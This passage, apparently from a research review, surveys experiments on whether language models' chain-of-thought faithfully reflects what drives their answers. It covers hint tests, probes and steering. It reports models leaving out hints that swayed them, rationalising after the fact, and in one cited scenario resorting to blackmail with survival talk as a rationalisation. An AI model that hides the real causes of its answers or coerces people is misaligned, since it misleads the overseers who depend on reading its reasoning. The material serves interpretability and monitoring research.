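In the usual version, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint and two reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When reinforcement learning had made a model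 use hints more, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, including flagships from late 2025 and early 2026. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

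These rates depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge can make an even larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, counted 53.9% of hints that cited a Stanford professor as acknowledged. A second classifier, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, counted 97.3% in the same responses.

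One run with the hint and one without also can't show that the hint caused a particular switch. On a hard question, a small change to the prompt may change the model's answer. If the model then picks one of the three other answers at random, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time.

Over many questions, the comparison shows that hints affect answers, but not how. A hint may lead straight to the answer, with the reasoning as a by-product, or it may bias what the model writes, which then leads to the answer. So if the written reasoning doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer, the text leaves out a cause, but it may still have influenced the answer.

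The hints are also so simple that a model can use one with almost no reasoning, as a commenter on *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* points out. The commenter is more hopeful about reading the chain of thought when the reasoning is so long and difficult that the model has to write it down, such as a plan to behave well in training to avoid being modified.

### Asking the question backwards

In a hint test, the researcher plants the influence that the model fails to mention. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting an influence in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no, and sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models.

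Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 samples when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. One response correctly explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 samples. One of those responses claimed that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either chain of thought looks plausible by itself.

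Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. And it had to do worse on the version where that leaning gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
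| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reported a rate of 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers have since removed many ambiguous questions, so most of the earlier rate probably came from the model reading an ambiguous question in two ways.

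Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models lean towards one answer and then write reasoning to fit it, but say that they have not established the direction of cause. Perhaps the wording of the question affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer, as in the text-only graph. That can't explain the 18% of unfaithful pairs, in the median model, where the model cited the same facts but argued differently. In another 52%, only the facts changed. They interpret this as motivated selection too, because the model gave a correct value in one version and an incorrect one in the other. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had selected pairs where the model did much better on one version. In a less common pattern, the model gave identical reasoning for both versions but failed to reverse its answer, which is hard to explain if the answer came from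 the text.

A related problem occurs in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out all n ≥ 2. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but the written argument doesn't justify it. The model may have guessed or had grounds that it didn't write down.

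### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, a researcher has to change the reasoning and keep the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

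In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find what percentage of the population own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then replaced a sentence of its reasoning with one that had 20% as the second figure. The model then calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, although the figure in the question was still 24%. This rules out the by-product graph for this question, assuming the model would not have changed its answer anyway.

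The effect varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning before answering, instead of answering at once, changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Ranking the tasks by how often a planted mistake changed the answer gave nearly the same order. The changes did not always improve the answers. Reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, but only from 42% to 43% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions where it also often changed the answer.

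Replacing the written reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering at once, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. The benefit of written reasoning therefore seems to come from its meaning, not from extra time to compute or information hidden in the choice of words.

Training strongly affects how much a model relies on its written reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, analytical and science questions. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for models trained to follow instructions and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

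They also measured the probability of the final answer after each step. In distilled models, this probability often jumped near the end, so the model needed most of its reasoning to reach the answer. In instruction-tuned models, it usually stayed flat except on hard questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was in between: its probabilities changed during the reasoning even when the answer ended up the same.

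Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of single steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's margin, which is the gap between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is

NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|,

where M_clean is the margin with the original reasoning and M_corrupt the margin after the edit. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two small models averaged about 96 and a third, Gemma-2-9B, averaged 61.

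On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% correctly but averaged −52, so corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, but reasoning with no effect on the answer would give a result near 0. The result better fits the two-route graph, in which the question leads to the right answer and the text makes the model less likely to give it. The deletion may also have raised the margin, whatever the corrupted step contained.

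The same problem affects their main claim, that the influence of the reasoning peaks 70–85% of the way through and then decays. Corrupting an early step also removes all the later ones, so a large effect may come from the missing text. They acknowledge that a small effect late on may mean only that the earlier steps were enough to settle the answer. On PrOntoQA, the influence peaked at the last step for two of their three models.

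### Resampling a sentence

Editing can also fail because the model would never have written the new text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model write the replacements itself. They took a chain of thought, went back to the start of one sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence, counting only runs where the replacement meant something different. The importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

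Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

summed over the possible answers a, where p(a) is how often the model gives answer a with a different sentence and q(a) is how often it does so with the original. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 90% of the time with the original sentence and 50% without it, the importance is about 0.51 nats. A sentence that makes no difference has an importance of 0.

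This is close to a randomised trial, because chance alone determines which sentence the model writes at that point. No earlier state of the model can explain why one run got the original sentence and another didn't.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought that a distilled model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt mattered more than those containing calculations. Forced answering, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once, gave the opposite result because it misses effects that take time to appear.

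One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with 20, four for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose the model then writes that it should check by converting the number. If a researcher makes it answer at that point, it will probably still give 20, even if that sentence later leads it to 19.

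In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with ordinary editing in scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains of thought barely changed how often the model went ahead. Sampling continuations from the model and picking one with the intended meaning had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour. So a planted sentence may have no effect because the model disregards text that doesn't fit what it was writing.

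Removing a sentence is difficult too, because the model may write it again, as Qwen3-32B did with its remarks about being tested. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence barely affected the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude that the talk of survival is more of a rationalisation than a cause. However, the runs where an idea never returns may differ from the others in other ways, so keeping only those runs makes the comparison less like a randomised trial.

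Macar and colleagues also traced how an unmentioned hint affects the answer. They gave a distilled model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and chose 40 where, over 100 runs, the hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint and pasted its first sentences into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The text carried the hint's bias without mentioning the hint, which they call "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait", which often begins a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

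Pasting text between prompts can in principle separate the two routes. Let Y(h, r) be how often the model gives the hinted answer, where h is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if not, and r₁ and r₀ are reasoning written with and without the hint. The total effect of the hint is

Y(1, r₁) − Y(0, r₀) = [Y(1, r₁) − Y(0, r₁)] + [Y(0, r₁) − Y(0, r₀)].

The first bracket is the direct effect, which bypasses the text, and the second is the indirect effect, which passes through it. If Y(1, r₁) is 60%, Y(0, r₁) is 50% and Y(0, r₀) is 20%, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, for a total of 40. The direct effect should be 0 if the text-only graph is right, and the indirect effect should be 0 if the by-product graph is right.

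Macar and colleagues did not quite measure the indirect effect, because they picked chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer. Pasting in text that reached (B) without a hint would probably also make (B) more likely. A fair estimate needs a random sample of the reasoning written with the hint, including runs that ended in other answers.

### Influence and faithfulness

Reasoning influences an answer if changing the reasoning would change the answer. It is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. Researchers have often used one of these properties to measure the other, but reasoning can have either one alone.

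Nudged reasoning influences the answer without being faithful, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same in distilled models. As these models wrote, the hinted answer became steadily more likely, though the text never acknowledged the hint. The researchers also found reasoning that correctly named a cause of the answer but did little to produce it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged the hint, but the hinted answer was already very likely before the reasoning began and stayed that way.

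The difference matters most when a researcher plants a mistake in the written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that a model already able to answer correctly must then give either the correct answer or the one its corrupted text leads to. Most users would want the correct answer, but it counts as a failure in a test that equates faithfulness with the text's influence on the answer.

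A model's initial confidence can also make these experiments misleading. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers mostly stayed the same with and without reasoning when the model's initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. A researcher who treats unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithfulness would therefore often flag questions on which the model was already confident, where unfaithful reasoning was less common.

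Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a similar objection to hint tests. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of activations, so any short account in words leaves most of it out. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test flagged as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures.

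That is reassuring only if the other measures work. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) tested several of them in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, using tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. They labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or not, and most measures did little better than guessing at predicting the labels. The best AUC was 0.70 for whole chains of thought and 0.59 for single steps. The measures also did worse on longer chains of thought, the kind that reasoning models write.

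### Is the case for unfaithfulness overstated?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that experiments like these had made people far too sceptical of chains of thought. Nobody knows how a model reaches its answer, so researchers test something easier, whether the answer depends on the text alone. Such dependence isn't necessary for faithfulness, because the text may accurately record a computation that also leads to the answer directly. It isn't sufficient either, because the text could carry a hidden message that differs from its apparent argument. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank had already argued that such tests can only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

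To show the problem with planted mistakes, nostalgebraist imagines an experimenter who asks you which language most people in Paris speak, then takes control of your voice and makes you explain that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to give the final answer. If you say "French", you contradict the explanation you seemed to give, and the experimenter concludes that it was unfaithful.

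Larger models can answer more questions before writing any reasoning, so this choice comes up more often for them. That could explain why Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks. It doesn't explain why very small models also scored badly on their measure. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a 13-billion-parameter model scored better than both smaller and larger ones.

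nostalgebraist adds that people leave things out when they explain their decisions too. Other ways of interpreting a model have the same weakness, since later parts of a network often compensate when a researcher edits an earlier part, and their results are much harder to read than English.

The criticism of planted mistakes seems right, and the weak effects that Macar and colleagues got from handwritten sentences support it. The reversed questions of Arcuschin and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because they inserted nothing into the model's reasoning and the models still gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. The factor missing from the reasoning is also important, since it determines whether the answer is right.

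But the same experiment gives nostalgebraist some support. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking contradicted themselves in well under 1% of pairs, although the criteria catch only large and consistent contradictions.

Researchers also often trust chains of thought too much. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. How much the text's incompleteness matters depends on what the text is used for. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggest that it might. Arcuschin and colleagues think that chains of thought are better for finding bad answers than for certifying good ones. An invalid step is a reason to doubt an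 answer regardless of how the model produced it, but even a valid argument may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Beliefs that never reach the text

All of these experiments change the prompt or the reasoning, so they can show at most that the text affected the answer. Suppose a researcher resamples the sentence "This appears to be a test" and the model refuses just as often. The sentence made no difference, but the model may have represented the request as a test since reading the prompt, and that representation may have caused the refusal. If refusals fall instead, the sentence mattered, but perhaps only because it mentioned a test, which might encourage refusal even if the model doesn't represent its own situation as a test. Similarly, in the blackmail experiment, sentences about survival had almost no effect, but a motive that the model never wrote down could have had a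 large one.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes of a model's activations could predict, before the reasoning began, whether the model would use a hint. The probes did this as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought. A researcher has to change the activations themselves to find out whether the state those probes read also causes the answer.

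## Has the model already chosen before it starts to reason?

Probes can often predict a model's final answer from its activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Steering the model along the direction that the probe found often changes the answer. Several researchers take this as evidence that the model chooses first and then writes reasoning to fit. But the answer might not be settled at that point, and the model might only be leaning toward one that its reasoning could still reverse. The traditional interpretation of Libet's experiments and Schurger's drift model disagree about a similar question, which is whether the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement shows that the decision has already been made.

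### Predicting answers and actions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso asked five small instruction-tuned models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The models had to judge whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a few premises.

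Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers saved the activations at the colon. They averaged these over the training questions that the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and over those it answered no (μ_no). The probe is the difference between the two averages,

w = μ_yes − μ_no,

and its score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between w and that question's activations. The prompt offered yes and no as options A and B in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting the letter.

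The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed. The ranges below cover the results for all five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
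| Social judgement | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes predicted answers best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out logical deductions during the reasoning but often have their answers to the other tasks beforehand. Within logical deduction, though, the model that gained the most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B (24 points), had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable. So reasoning can help a model even when a probe predicts its answer fairly well in advance.

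Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on the When2Call benchmark and on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Just before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

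The AUC then dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, up to a fifth of the total, either the early probe was wrong or the model's decision changed. GPT-OSS-20B, tested separately, showed less agreement early on.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It could also come from the probe's position. Each probe reads the activations at a single token, and a token a few words into the reasoning may carry little information about the choice. Later tokens can still get that information from the end of the prompt through attention.

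### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and sorted the hinted responses by comparing the two answers:

- Motivated: the model gives the hinted answer, but gives a different one without the hint.
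- Resistant: the model gives the same answer with and without the hint, and it is not the hinted one.
- Aligned: the model gives the hinted answer with or without the hint.

A motivated response and an aligned one both end in the hinted answer, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the hint. The software always picked the most likely next token, so random sampling could not cause the model to switch answers. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint.

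A probe applied before the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the whole chain of thought and the answer. When applied after the reasoning, the probe did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma and slightly better for Llama. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might close some of that gap.

Distinguishing motivated responses from all others was harder. Before the reasoning, the probes' AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, far below what Cox and colleagues found for anachronisms. A probe could reach that level without detecting a choice. For example, models may follow hints more often on questions that are hard for them, and the probe may be detecting the difficulty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features help cause the motivated reasoning.

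They also trained a probe to recover which option the hint had named. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions from the MMLU dataset with a hint attributed to an expert, the probe's accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning. It fell almost to chance (0.25) in the middle and rose to 0.95 at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret the rise as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer.

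However, the hint was just as readable at the end in cases where the model had not followed it. The hint stays in the prompt, so a model could still refer to it at the end while rejecting it. The U-shape therefore shows when information about the hint is easy to read, not when the model chooses to follow it.

### From predictable to decided

A probe can predict a choice by detecting the features of the prompt that will lead to it. The BFCL test set combines requests that one of the listed tools can handle with requests that none of them can. A probe that detected whether a tool fits the request would predict tool calls well even if the model had not yet made a choice.

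Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, checked for this by comparing a probe with a classifier that saw only the prompt text. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and chose whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but by then it may have been detecting what the model had written.

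Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to choose without reasoning first. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this model's choice with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. Their method can therefore detect an early choice when there is one, which makes the weak result for the reasoning model more convincing.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) found no early answer on an artificial task in which the model must work through rules to choose between several candidates. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% of these questions right with reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt recovered its final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing (18.0%). Larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, memorised the training examples but did no better on new ones.

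Once the reasoning has begun, a probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested probes on the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained at the same position to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the researchers can't say what caused the reversal.

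The near-perfect probes for anachronisms must have detected something about how the particular model responds to the question, not just the correct answer implied by the prompt. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of those questions right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. If the model's mistakes fell evenly on both answers, a probe that detected the correct answer perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of about 0.67. The much higher AUC means the probe was predicting the model's mistakes too.

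That could still be a leaning. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a prompt leaves the outcome open by sampling ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. The prompts tested six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some responses and not in others.

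All ten runs share the same activations at the end of the prompt, so when their outcomes differ, those activations can encode how likely each outcome is but not which one will occur. The share of prompts where the outcome is still open at that point is probably higher than Kortukov and colleagues measured, because a model that behaves one way 90% of the time will still give ten matching responses about 35% of the time.

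A probe can score well even on prompts where the model has not settled its response. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time on half the prompts in a test set and 10% of the time on the other half, and a probe can tell perfectly which half a prompt belongs to. With one response per prompt, the probe's AUC is 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.90.

An AUC of 0.99 or more leaves much less room for chance. If the model reasons as it usually does, nearly every answer must then follow from its state at the end of the prompt. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model (see the first table), even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed before the reasoning "but held defeasibly", which this report calls a strong leaning. The social judgements are closer to decisions, since misleading reasoning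 changed at most 38% of them.

GPT-5 wrote the misleading edits, so they show that reasoning can reverse an early answer, but not how often a model's own reasoning does. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) may have found some reversals that came from the model's own reasoning. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk there or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10.

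Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of the six runs Jo examined that ended in "drive". This could mean that the model leaned towards walking until its reasoning overturned that very late, or that the oracle misread the activations. Even when Jo gave it activations from the written recommendation to drive, the oracle answered "drive" in only three of the six runs. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In the runs that ended in "walk", the oracle recovered the written recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive.

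### Steering the early signal

To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer, at every token after the prompt. They did this on questions the model had answered correctly, and always steered towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction damages it, and a model that guesses will change its answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. With random directions, the share of changed answers levelled off at about half. For every model and task, steering along w changed more answers than random steering did. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

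Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction in the same way, from the average activations before the reasoning in runs with and without a tool call. They added it while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The table gives the share of choices that changed at three steering strengths. Each row covers 100 test cases with the model's reasoning switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Steered towards | Weak | Medium | Strong |
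|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | No tool call | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Tool call | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | No tool call | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Tool call | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | No tool call | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Tool call | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | No tool call | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Tool call | 29% | 52% | 79% |

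The abstract gives a range of 7–79%, but some settings fell below it, including one without reasoning where only 2% of choices changed. A direction for true and false statements, taken from an unrelated task, changed no choices. The effect is therefore specific to the tool-call direction, though its size depends heavily on the model and benchmark.

On When2Call, steering GLM-Z1-9B away from tool calls changed about 10% of its choices at every steering strength, although a probe could predict those choices with an AUC above 0.90. The steering direction may hold mostly a copy of the choice that the model doesn't use, or the model may contain other copies that the steering did not affect.

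Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without. On When2Call, strong steering away from tool calls changed 49% of its choices with reasoning and 18% without, and steering towards them changed 62% with reasoning and 29% without. This is hard to explain if the reasoning is only a by-product of a choice already made. A more natural explanation is that steering affects the text the model writes, and that text then influences its choice. However, Qwen3-4B may instead be less certain of its choice when it reasons.

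*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) locates an early answer more precisely, in models from three families. As a model reads each option in a multiple-choice question, its activations on the option's last few tokens and the delimiter that follows encode how correct the option is. Steering the activations along the direction that encodes correctness led the models to make up reasoning for whichever option the researchers had chosen. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, which matches the lower AUC that Cox and colleagues found for logical deduction.

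Such a direction can't be the whole explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this mechanism is impossible for some questions. For instance, if a prompt lists the options before the question, the activations at an option can't encode whether it is correct, because the model can attend only to earlier tokens. The post also argues that models seem to use a similar mechanism for these questions as for others.

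### Confabulation and non-entailment

Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning from runs in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In confabulation, the reasoning contains a false premise, and the answer follows from it. For example, one steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player to support its answer that a sentence about him was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In hallucination, a premise is false and the answer doesn't follow either.

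In a random sample of 200 of these runs, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be a mistake, since their answers were wrong. When GPT-5-mini labelled the same runs again, 81.5% got the same label.

The large share of hallucination, which grew with stronger steering, suggests that steering often damaged the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that damage can't be the whole explanation, because random steering was less effective. They add that confabulation requires a false premise that happens to support the steered answer, which a model with broken reasoning would rarely produce.

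Another objection is that steering may directly change only the text the model writes, which may then change the answer. In that case w would represent some feature of the reasoning, and the model would have no answer until the reasoning produced one. Cox and colleagues respond by citing cases of non-entailment, where the answer changed even though the text did not support the new one. In those runs the effect must have bypassed the written reasoning.

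That reply works for the non-entailment runs, but it makes a different explanation more likely. The steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no", which would produce this same mixture of true premises and a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues concede that non-entailment fits either account, and they take no position on whether their steering edits an early commitment. They still argue that w represents something relevant to the answer, because they computed it only from activations before the reasoning and steering with it also changes the premises that models write.

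Steering's effect on the last word alone can't explain confabulation, since the model writes the false premise first. But confabulation doesn't require an early choice either, because the steering was also on while the model wrote the premise. If w represents plausibility, adding it could make the model more likely to name a sport that fits the rest of the sentence. The model could then reason from the false premise to the answer in the usual way, and the reasoning would be a cause of the answer.

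Esakkiraja and colleagues found similar reasoning when steering changed a tool call. They had GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the original. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on When2Call, the two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the changed choices. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it still noted that the tool did not match the request, but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

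Esakkiraja and colleagues call this rationalisation. The text does contain a bad argument, but the judges saw only the text, so they could not tell whether the choice or the argument came first. Steering may have made the tool seem more suitable at each step, and this may have led to the choice.

It is also unclear whether w represents an answer. When Cox and colleagues checked which words w makes more likely, they found general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They conclude that the probes read concepts that determine the answer in context, and that such a concept can reasonably count as the pre-committed answer. But a representation of the sentence as impossible is a belief about the sentence rather than an answer. On this task each belief always corresponds to the same answer, so no probe could distinguish the two. A researcher could separate them by asking whether the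 sentence contains an anachronism in half the trials and whether it is free of anachronisms in the other half. A direction for the belief would then predict "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

### Reasoning models

The five models in the main experiment had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and got much weaker results. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there, steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle most answers during the chain of thought, because reinforcement learning rewards them for reasoning that leads to correct answers.

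The method could also be at fault. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they think this design needs a different technique. Steering did change many of the choices made by Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. But those choices were about whether to call a tool, which may be easier to decide before reasoning than the questions in the other experiment.

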